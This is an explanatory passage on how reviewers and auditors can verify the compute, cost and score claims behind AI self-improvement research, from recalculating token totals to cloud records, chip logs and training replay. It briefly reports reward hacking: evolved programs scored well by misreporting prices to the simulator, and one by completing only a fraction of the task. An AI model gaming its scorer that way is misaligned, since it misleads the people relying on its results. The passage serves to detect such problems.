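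To find costs missing from a report, which arithmetic on the listed items can't reveal, a reviewer can go through the steps of the loop and look for a cost at each: pilots, proposals, tests of rejected candidates, judge calls, failed runs, human repairs and the final test. Multiplying the number of candidates by the price of one test gives a rough minimum for the search cost. If a loop tested 80 candidates at USD 20 each, the tests cost USD 1,600, so a reported search cost of USD 400 probably leaves out most of the testing.

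A reviewer should check the baseline in the same way. Wang and colleagues ran their own system three times on each benchmark but ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents once. On Terminal-Bench, they took the baseline scores from another paper, in which one baseline, Meta-Harness, used the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 to propose its changes. They disclose all of this, but a copied score reflects the budget of the original run, which a reviewer has to look up. The two scores should also measure the same thing. Wang and colleagues' system stops attempting a task once an agent has solved it, so its score appears to count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds in up to ten generations, which wouldn't be comparable to a baseline's score on a single attempt.

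A paper can also repeat a result without testing it. Li and colleagues state that they didn't rerun the Darwin Gödel Machine, so their table isn't a second measurement of its gains.

Figures that pass every check may still be false. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) print two tables of plausible test scores and ask readers to pick the real one, although they invented both.

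### Recalculating the token study

Oved and colleagues' study of 600 evolutionary runs publishes enough detail for a real check. Each combination of system and task had 8,000 proposals, in 40 runs of 200. The appendices list the tokens per proposal for all 15 combinations, and the mean is 27,961. That gives

$$8{,}000 \times 27{,}961 \approx 224\ \text{million tokens}$$

for an average combination. In the main text, Oved and colleagues put the average at 194 million, which is 13 percent lower.

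Before raising this discrepancy, a reviewer should look for an explanation and check which other figures agree. Most do, and the published averages for the three systems match the appendices to the nearest token. But the highest total in the text, 309 million, is 8,000 times the highest figure in the tables. Oved and colleagues also mention 1,200 runs in one place, which includes another 600 they ran with two other models.

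The lowest total given in the text is 108 million, but the lowest among the 15 combinations is 125 million. The 108 million figure does match the lowest total from when Oved and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Accidentally including the Haiku runs would explain the low end of the range but not the average, because all 21 combinations average 213 million. Unfinished runs are another possibility, since about 6,900 proposals per combination instead of 8,000 would give 194 million. The appendices don't include enough information to tell whether either explanation is right.

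The answer wouldn't change the study's main result, because the comparison with independent sampling uses each run's own token log and stops long before either total. A fair question would therefore be short and neutral:

> The appendices give a mean of 27,961 tokens per proposal, which by my calculation is about 224 million for 8,000 proposals. The text gives 194 million. Do the two figures cover the same runs, and did every run reach 200 proposals?

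The reviewer shows the calculation, so the authors can point out a mistake in it, and suggests two ordinary reasons without alleging an error.

A reviewer has more reason to question another figure in the same paper. The comparisons ended when the 8,000 independent samples ran out, reportedly at 28 to 48 million tokens. But no sample used fewer than 4,064 tokens, so 8,000 samples would use at least 32.5 million. The 28 million figure fits Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, if the count excludes failed samples. In that task, 38 percent of the samples produced no usable program, and the other 4,898 used roughly 5,700 tokens each, or 28 million in total. In the Haiku experiment, by contrast, the limits match the tokens used by all 8,000 attempts.

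If the main Cloudcast comparison omitted failed samples from the token count, including them would give sampling only about 61 percent as many usable programs for the same number of tokens. The last doubling of the sample count raised the Cloudcast score by 3.6 percent, so the correction might move the result by 2 or 3 percent in evolution's favour. That is small, but it could reverse sampling's only win, which was by 1 percent on Cloudcast.

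### With the logs and the code

A reviewer with access to the logs can compare them with the provider's invoice, preferably day by day. If the invoice lists USD 35 for 14 March and the log has no calls on that date, the team may have run a pilot and forgotten to log it, another project may have used the same account, or the provider may bill by a different time zone. If the log exceeds the invoice, the team could have used a second account or had free credits. A reviewer shouldn't expect an exact match, since Weinberger and Hozez left 8.7 percent unexplained.

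Checking every entry is rarely practical, so auditors draw samples. The formula for repeated attempts applies here too. If 5 percent of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. A few long calls can make up most of a bill, so it is better to sample entries with probability proportional to their cost than with equal probability.

Checking a sample of log entries can't reveal calls that were never logged. The reviewer therefore also needs to pick things the loop left behind, such as a saved candidate, a test result or a job in the cluster's scheduler, and check that the log includes the compute they used. Missing candidate numbers and unexplained gaps in time are the obvious places to start. If the files contain candidates 1 to 36 and 42 to 80, the reviewer should ask what happened to the other five.

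Keita and Homan's main complaint about ordinary logs is that authors control them and choose which runs to share. Their program, K-Veritas, monitors each run and sends a record to an independent service, which signs it. Later changes to the record would invalidate the signature. The service also registers failed and interrupted runs, so readers can see how many runs took place and how many the authors kept. This improves on ordinary logs, but Keita and Homan acknowledge that K-Veritas can't detect runs that authors do outside it.

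A reviewer can replay the selection with almost no compute by applying the paper's stated rule to the logged scores and checking whether it picks the same candidates. If the rule was to accept only a new best score but the loop accepted a lower-scoring candidate, a person may have stepped in, or the team may have retested a candidate and kept only one of the scores. To replay a rule that involves chance, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's choice of parents, the reviewer also needs the random seed.

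Then the reviewer should run the winning program and check that it does the whole task. This is how Oved and colleagues found the scheduler that had placed only 3 of 300 transactions. They reran a candidate only when its score would beat the best valid one so far, which took about six reruns per search instead of 200.

A rerun with the same scorer can reproduce a false score. On Cloudcast, the simulator took transfer prices from the plan each program submitted, so a program could get a good score every time by reporting low prices. Oved and colleagues caught this only by comparing the submitted prices with those of the original network. Removing one such program lowered EvoX's advantage over sampling from 8 to 5 percent. Seven of the 120 winning Cloudcast programs wouldn't run again. Oved and colleagues advise storing a measure of completeness with every candidate during the search, which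 would make these reruns unnecessary.

### With a budget

The experiment that needs the fewest resources is usually to retest the starting and final agents on held-out tasks, or to retrain the final model on new seeds, as METR and Vals AI did.

Repeating part of the loop tests different claims. If the models are still available, ten rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine at USD 275 each would cost about an eighth of the full run and show whether the stated cost per round is realistic. About half of that system's candidates kept the ability to edit code, so ten rounds should produce around five such candidates. The chance of getting one or none is less than 1 percent. The reviewer should choose the starting round at random, since the authors might offer their best stretch. Ten rounds can't confirm the final score, which depends on how improvements build up over the whole run.

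#### How many repetitions a gain needs

Wang and colleagues' system averaged 68 percent on Polyglot over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Their single rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 58 percent. A reviewer needs to know how much each method's score varies between runs to judge whether that 10-point gap could be luck.

If both systems' scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the gap is $\sigma\sqrt{1/3+1}$, or about $1.15\sigma$. For $\sigma$ = 2 points, the gap is more than four standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference. For $\sigma$ = 6, it is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. Three runs are too few to tell whether $\sigma$ is 2 or 6. A measured standard deviation of 2.0 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1 to 12.6, and on one of the puzzle benchmarks the same system's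 measured value was 6.1. The variation in the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores can't be estimated from a single run.

To plan a repeat, the reviewer decides how large a true gain, $\Delta$, the experiment should be able to detect. The number of runs needed for each method is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of size $\Delta$. For $\sigma$ = 6 and $\Delta$ = 10, the formula gives 5.7 runs per method. Estimating $\sigma$ from the same runs adds about one more, so each method needs seven. At Wang and colleagues' prices of USD 126 and USD 281 a run, the fourteen runs cost about USD 2,850.

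| True gain | Runs per method, $\sigma$ = 2 | $\sigma$ = 4 | $\sigma$ = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 points | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 points | 8 | 29 | 64 |

Detecting a 3-point gain with $\sigma$ = 6 would take 64 runs of each method, or about USD 26,000. Few reviewers could pay for that, and the authors probably didn't pay for it either, so it makes sense to ask for a weaker claim.

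More runs on the same 50 tasks also can't show that the gain would carry over to other tasks. If an agent solves 68 percent of tasks in general, its score would vary by about 6.6 points from one random set of 50 to the next, and reducing that uncertainty requires more tasks.

Large variation between runs isn't unusual. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 repeats of an experiment on finding security flaws that the original researchers had run twice. In one configuration, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50 to 82 percent.

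### What conference artefact reviews check

Many conferences invite authors to submit an artefact, meaning the code, data and instructions behind a paper, for separate review. ACM, the computing society, recommends three kinds of badge in *Artifact Review and Badging*. "Available" means readers can get the artefact. "Evaluated" means reviewers found it functional or reusable. "Results Validated" means an independent group obtained the paper's result, using either the authors' artefact or its own.

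Only a validation badge covers the published numbers. Keita and Homan point out that the evaluation badges certify that code can produce results, but authors could still report figures from a different, luckier run. Artefact review is also optional, and at most venues it happens after acceptance.

Reviewers have little guidance and limited time. According to *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026), the criteria describe each badge but don't define how to check whether an artefact qualifies. Each reviewer typically handles one to three artefacts, and the systems conference EuroSys needed 98 committee members in 2025.

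As a rule of thumb, the secartifacts site's guidance for security conferences counts a result as reproduced if it falls within 5 percent of the published value. That suits a stable measurement but would be too strict for a self-improvement loop. Wang and colleagues averaged 82.7 percent on one benchmark, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Five percent of that average is 4.1 points, so about half of honest single reruns would fail even if the average is exactly right. The guidance also lets reviewers consider whether the results agree qualitatively, and it notes that some experiments take too long to repeat in full.

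Researchers who try to run artefacts often find problems. For *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026), Muttakin, Mondal and Roy spent about 650 person-hours on 100 artefacts from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. They got 40 to run fully, only 13 of them without changes. Of those 40, 14 reproduced the original results.

Experiments that call commercial language models did worse. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers and found 18 that used OpenAI models and seemed to have complete artefacts. Five could be made to run, and none reproduced fully, though two did so partly. They also found that about half of the artefacts with a "reusable" badge no longer met its requirements a year later. (They count 16 such badges in one place, while their figures for the two conferences add up to 15, but "about half" holds either way.)

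A failed rerun doesn't show that the original result was wrong. In one case studied by Angermeir and colleagues, the original paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9 percent of Python programs correctly, but none of 15 reruns exceeded 56 percent. The paper hadn't specified which version of GPT-4 it used, so the reruns may have tested a different one. At least four of the 18 artefacts depended on models that OpenAI had withdrawn. Software also ages, and some of the ICSE artefacts were ten years old.

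Whether artefact review helps is less clear. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences. Only about 18 percent of the papers had an available artefact that worked, and introducing review committees made no statistically significant difference to availability or functionality. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), however, cites evidence from leading security conferences that review improves the success rate of reproductions. Both findings could be true if review makes artefacts work better but doesn't lead more authors to share them. All this evidence concerns results, though, and an artefact can reproduce a paper's score even if the paper's resource statement omits half the resources used.

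### What benchmark audits check

The MLPerf benchmark has stricter checks because companies use its results to sell products. Submitters must hand over code, scripts, system descriptions and result logs. Every submitter then reviews at least one other submission. Objections must cite the lines of code and the rule they break, and a committee that includes the competitors decides on each objection. The committee may waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2 percent and doesn't affect the ranking.

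Competitors have a conflict of interest as reviewers, but they have the knowledge and motivation to find faults. In the first round of the inference benchmark, which measures how fast systems run trained models, reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 results from the division with the strictest rules. Some submissions missed accuracy or speed requirements, and some submitters had misread the rules. Automatic checks found many of the problems, so only about three engineers needed to go through the submissions by hand. The organisers published 166 of the results.

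Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *MLPerf Releases Over 1,200 results for leading ML inference systems* reports that a later round added random audits by third parties. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (2022) describes the audit procedure. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, connects to the system, and checks that its hardware and software match the submission. The auditor then picks tests to rerun, and by convention each new result should be within 2 percent of the original. A session takes at least four hours.

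Two of Jiang's checks would transfer well to self-improving systems. If a submission includes power measurements, the auditor compares the period covered by the power log with the period of the run. This would catch an energy figure that omits, for example, the first hour. The auditor can also have the submitter damage the model slightly, such as by removing a layer. Accuracy should then collapse while speed stays about the same. If accuracy doesn't fall, the system may be returning stored answers. A reviewer could similarly change the numbers or names in a few benchmark tasks and see whether a self-improved agent still solves them.

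MLPerf's separate training benchmark also does well at reducing the effect of luck on results. Submitters must repeat each test a set number of times, from 3 to 40 in the list in Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction*. The organisers discard the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* warns that the averages can still be off by very roughly 2.5 percent for image tasks and 5 percent for others. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, anyone who publishes an MLPerf result that hasn't been through MLCommons' review must label it as unverified. A journal could easily require the same label for resource statements that nobody has checked.

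An MLPerf audit covers one run of a finished system, not the months of tuning before it. A similar audit of a self-improved agent would give a reliable figure for the compute and energy used to run the agent, but it wouldn't check how much the search that produced the agent used. The reviewer would still need the logs and invoices for that.

### Warning signs

Each of these signs has an ordinary explanation, and a reviewer should ask about it before suspecting anything worse.

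| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Question to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The search cost is less than the number of candidates times the price of a test | Weak candidates took only a short test | How many tasks did each candidate attempt? |
| GPU-hours exceed GPUs times days | The team also used a second cluster | Which machines ran which jobs? |
| GPU energy equals rated power times hours | The team estimated it and forgot to say so | Is this a reading or a calculation? |
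| No whole number of solved tasks gives the score | Crashed tasks dropped out, or the score is an average | How many tasks and runs does the score cover? |
| The statement lists no pilots or failed runs | The team reused settings from an earlier project | How did you choose the settings, and what did that cost? |
| The loop ran several times and the baseline once | The baseline was expensive | How much does the baseline vary between runs? |
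| The baseline's score comes from another paper | Its model is no longer available | What model and budget produced that score? |
| Two systems have identical scores and costs | Somebody copied a row by mistake | Can you share the logs of both runs? |
| Candidate numbers or days are missing from the log | A crash or maintenance | What does the invoice show for those days? |
| The invoice exceeds the log | Another project shared the account | Which other work does the invoice cover? |
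| The score suddenly jumps far above all earlier ones | A real discovery | Does the program complete the whole task under a separate check? |
| The run ended just after its best score | The limit happened to fall there | When did you set the stopping rule, and where did you record it? |

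## Verifying a developer's totals from outside

The largest AI laboratories make some of the boldest claims about self-improvement, usually without providing an itemised resource statement or logs that a reviewer could check. Outsiders have to either estimate the totals from hardware, electricity and spending, or trust someone who has seen the records.

### What the laboratories report

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic added that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

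Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what that figure implies. Suppose every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning, and this work used to take a share $s$ of an engineer's time. However fast the coding becomes, output can't rise by more than a factor of $1/s$. If $s$ was one half, output can at most double. An eightfold rise is possible only if $s$ was 12.5 percent or less. So either engineers did little besides coding, or AI sped up the other work too, or much of the new code belongs to projects that people would once have skipped. One such project comes from Anthropic, where Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors in April. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years.

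Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments still need compute. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering made overall AI progress only 15 to 20 percent faster.

Anthropic gives a resource figure for one of its results. Its agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and closed 97 percent of the gap between a known floor and ceiling. They took 800 cumulative hours and about USD 18,000 of compute. Two researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. At METR's rate of USD 150 an hour, two 40-hour weeks of their time would cost USD 12,000, so the agents closed about four times as much of the gap for 50 percent more money. But Anthropic doesn't give the researchers' compute, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly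 to production-scale models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more figures on agent use. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of agent running time each) for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than USD 600 of tokens a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than USD 7,000 each. The average must therefore have been at least USD 940. These figures can't be converted into GPU-hours, because OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices and an agent's running time includes waiting for programs to finish.

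### Separating self-improvement from growth

OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, and noted that its available compute had grown significantly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, from the equivalent of 384,000 H100s to 1.74 million. Unless the number of experimenters grew as fast, each would have had more compute and could have run more experiments even without help from AI.

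To separate self-improvement from growth, an outsider would need at least these figures for each year:

| Figure | What it helps to separate |
| --- | --- |
| Training compute of each model | Better methods from bigger training runs |
| Compute used for experiments | Better ideas from more trials |
| Compute used by research agents | The gain from AI help from its cost |
| Number of researchers and engineers | AI help from hiring |
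| Efficiency gains, with the scale of each test | New methods from old ones that work better at large scale |

The last row matters because some methods help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A company that adopted it and then bought more chips would become more efficient without having a new idea. Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to settle the size of this effect.

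Outsiders can estimate some experiment compute from published research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates it for 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that the requirements of the resource-intensive ones doubled each year. This method covers only published ideas, so it can't give a laboratory's total.

OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), has sections on agent use, code, experiments, a capability index and the cost of agent use relative to human labour. It has no section on total compute or headcount.

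METR saw many of the missing figures during its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, including training compute for both pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

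Ruling out training compute removes one important alternative explanation, but growth in compute for experiments remains another. Tadepalli showed with a model that this growth could account for much of what looks like AI's contribution.

### Estimating training compute from hardware

When a developer doesn't publish its training FLOP, outsiders can multiply the number of chips, the training time, the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation. Epoch AI uses this method for many of the models in its database. OpenAI wrote, for example, that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100's peak at 16-bit precision is $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, and Epoch assumed 30 percent utilisation:

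$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Both the number format and the utilisation in this example are assumptions. Epoch considers utilisation of 30 to 50 percent typical for large training runs, but one of its analyses found estimates for only 22 models. The hardware is often unknown as well. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of what hardware was used to train at least 40 percent of top models.

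DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of the method. Its token count gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. An outsider who knew only its 2.664 million pre-training GPU-hours, and assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 30 to 50 percent utilisation, would get 2.8 to 4.7 × $10^{24}$, a range that includes the correct figure. An outsider who also knew that DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic at 8-bit precision, and used the 8-bit peak with the same utilisation, would get 5.7 to 9.5 × $10^{24}$, which is at least 70 percent too high. The extra information makes the estimate worse because the training ran far below the chip's peak 8-bit speed.

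#### The estimates for Claude

Estimates are even less certain when the GPU-hours are secret. In his December 2026 post, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under $10^{26}$ FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, shows one outsider, Vladimir Nesov, revising his estimate after this news. (Another participant notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning.)

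Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. He chose a model size that would give Anthropic a plausible profit margin at its prices, then assumed a number of training tokens. The table shows both versions. The FLOP figures are calculated with the $6ND$ rule, and the GPU-hours are calculated assuming H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

| | Original guess | Revised guess |
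| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters used per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training FLOP | $3.0 \times 10^{26}$ | $7.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| GPU-hours | 107 million | 51 million |

Small changes in the assumptions can together change an estimate a lot. For a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training FLOP grow with the square of the model's size, so a model 31 percent smaller needs about half the compute. Halving the tokens per parameter halves it again, to about a quarter of the original FLOP. If the run is also assumed to use 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, the GPU-hours fall only by about half, because an H100 does 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit speed.

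The revised figure may be wrong too. Anthropic's statement covers "most" of the year's models without naming them, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers a particular Opus model. If it covers the Opus 4 models, the original guess was at least three times too high.

#### Estimates of a whole fleet

Epoch also estimates each laboratory's total compute. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converted this to 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, using the power draw of each chip type and NVIDIA's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, when the spending method gave 506,000 and the power method gave 384,000.

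The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure for its power capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. By that measure, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but it reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have grown late in the year or that its chips may have been cheaper. Either explanation would make the figures compatible, but an outsider can't tell which is true.

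A fleet estimate also can't show how large any one training run was. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 1.74 million H100s could perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in only about 40 hours.

### What 10²⁶ FLOP takes in chips and electricity

An H100's peak speed is about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilisation, $10^{26}$ FLOP therefore takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 3{,}600} \approx 70\ \text{million GPU-hours}$$

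At the H100's rated 700 watts, this is about 49 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 49 million kilowatt-hours. The answer depends heavily on utilisation and number format:

| Utilisation | 16-bit GPU-hours | 16-bit energy | 8-bit GPU-hours | 8-bit energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 140 million | 98 GWh | 70 million | 49 GWh |
| 30% | 94 million | 66 GWh | 47 million | 33 GWh |
| 40% | 70 million | 49 GWh | 35 million | 25 GWh |
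| 50% | 56 million | 39 GWh | 28 million | 20 GWh |

The only strict limit comes from assuming 100 percent utilisation, which no real training run reaches. Even at 8-bit precision, H100s need at least about 14 million GPU-hours to do $10^{26}$ FLOP. A company with 1,000 H100s has only 8.8 million GPU-hours a year, so it can't have trained a $10^{26}$ FLOP model on them in a year. The limit rules out almost nothing for a company with a million chips.

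The energy figures are estimates that cover only the GPUs, at their rated power. To estimate a whole cluster's power, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for other equipment, and by a discount factor of 0.85. That gives about 1,200 watts per H100. With a PUE of 1.2, the 70 million GPU-hours would use about 101 GWh at the site's meter, twice the GPU-only estimate. Newer chips would use less, since by Epoch's figures a GB200 does about 1.8 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as an H100.

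Estimating compute from an electricity bill is just as uncertain. A site full of H100s that used 101 GWh could have done $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at 16-bit precision and 20 percent utilisation, or $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation. The site may also have used some of the electricity to answer customers' queries.

### Cloud records and power meters

Proving that a developer used at least a given amount of compute is easier than proving that it used no more than that, because proving an upper limit requires a complete list of the chips the developer could have used. Developers who say that their self-improvement loop needed few resources are claiming an upper limit, and one unlisted cluster could make that claim false.

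Cloud providers already hold much of the evidence. According to Epoch, they own virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity, so they have records of which chips each laboratory rented and for how long. A compute auditor could ask a cloud provider to confirm a laboratory's GPU-hours directly, as financial auditors often ask a bank to confirm a client's balance.

Providers' records don't show what the customer did with the chips, and an auditor would need records from every provider to check a total. Anthropic, for example, mainly used Amazon and Google in 2025, then added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. The auditor would also need a rule on whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to sell a laboratory's models to their own customers. Epoch says this choice can change its estimates by 10 to 25 percent. Checking providers' records works less well for Google DeepMind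 and Meta's AI laboratory, because their parent companies allocate much of their compute and would be confirming their own figures.

Power meter readings are harder to dispute, and the utility company usually has its own. But a single training run can be small compared with the developer's total power. A $10^{26}$ FLOP run lasting 90 days would need about 32,500 H100s and draw about 47 megawatts at the site, around 2.5 percent of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. Meter readings are most useful for a site that the developer says is idle, or uses for only one project.

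An auditor who checks only one model can also mistake a shift of GPUs between models for a large fall in total use. In August 2026, security concerns led OpenAI to restrict where its staff could run its Astra model. The next week, in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the GPUs and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

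### Auditors inside the laboratory

An auditor inside the company can see what the chips were used for. METR's assessment of Anthropic tested this approach in practice. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks there and did about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

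The assessment wasn't a full audit of compute. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to share can't be sure the records are complete.

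Outside reviewers have publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

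METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could cost it future access. More auditors would reduce that pressure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic includes compute allocation among three measures it wants to make public. To check them, it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Mowshowitz goes further and supports having the US Congress subpoena the full evidence.

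### Logs signed by the chips

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should record evidence of large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would check fingerprints from a sample of chips against this record. Governments would also track who owned the chips, so that none could escape inspection.

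The sample can be small. If hidden, the 90-day run above would occupy 1.9 percent of a fleet of 1.74 million H100s. Inspecting about 160 randomly chosen chips would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that took part, by the formula for repeated attempts. A run that used a tenth as many chips would require a sample about ten times as large.

This calculation assumes that the register of chips is complete and that nobody can forge or erase the fingerprints. Inspectors also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 can already sign a statement identifying themselves and the software that controls them, but the statement doesn't show how much training they were used for.

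### Replaying or proving the training

A developer can also save the model's weights at regular points, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier reruns a few randomly chosen segments and checks that each one produces the next saved weights. If the developer divides a $10^{26}$ FLOP run into 1,000 segments, rerunning ten takes 1 percent of the run's compute, or about 700,000 GPU-hours. If a fifth of the segments were false, the ten would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one false one.

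Even an honest rerun may not match the original exactly, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier must either accept small differences, which leaves some room for cheating, or make the arithmetic repeatable. Verde, a system published in 2025, makes it repeatable with software that gives identical results on different kinds of GPU. Several contractors run the same job, and if their answers differ, a referee finds the first operation where they disagree and reruns only that. The method works if at least one contractor is honest, but it at least doubles the compute the job uses.

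A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer show that it followed the stated training procedure without revealing the data or the weights. The verifier would need to trust the mathematics and the proof software, but not the developer. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step, on 16 images, for a network with 10 million parameters. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is 45,000 times as many parameters.

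Neither method can show that the developer did no other training. A company could replay its final run perfectly and leave out 50 failed ones. Verifying a total that includes rejected candidates also requires cloud records, chip logs or an auditor.

| Evidence | What it can show | Whom the outsider must trust | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud records | Chips rented, and for how long | Every provider | Ordinary billing data, seldom open to outsiders |
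| Site power | Roughly how much computing a site could have done | The utility or site operator | Mature meters, rough conversion to FLOP |
| Independent auditor | What the chips were for | The auditor, and the company's records | Tried at Anthropic in 2026 |
| Signed chip logs | Which chips took part in a run | The manufacturer and the chip register | Chips can sign their identity, but training logs are a proposal |
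| Replay | That the stated steps produced the model | Whoever reruns them | Working research systems |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without revealing the model | The proof software | Small networks only |

A loop that changes only a harness has no training steps to replay. An outside team can show its bill from a model provider, but a laboratory runs its research agents on its own models, so it has no such bill. The nearest equivalent is its internal record of every model call, and only an auditor with access could compare that record with the cloud bill.

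### Secrecy and cost

Laboratories object that resource figures help their competitors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that disclosing even the $10^{26}$ figure harmed the company competitively, but thought the issue had become too important to keep secret. Nesov's revision suggests that this harm is real, since one approximate upper limit led him to cut his estimate of a model's size by almost a third.

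Old figures are less sensitive than new ones, so a company could give an auditor its GPU-hours now and publish them after it has replaced the model. Secrecy also limits how well a laboratory can compare itself with its competitors. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledged that it can't see their data.

Expense is a weaker objection for the largest developers. METR's visit took roughly 27 person-weeks, or about USD 165,000 at USD 150 an hour. A large training run that uses 70 million GPU-hours at USD 2 each costs USD 140 million, so the audit would cost about a thousandth as much, though a complete check of every cluster would cost more. Replaying 1 percent of the run would add USD 1.4 million. A small company whose entire search cost USD 5,000 couldn't justify either expense, but it can usually publish its logs and invoices instead.
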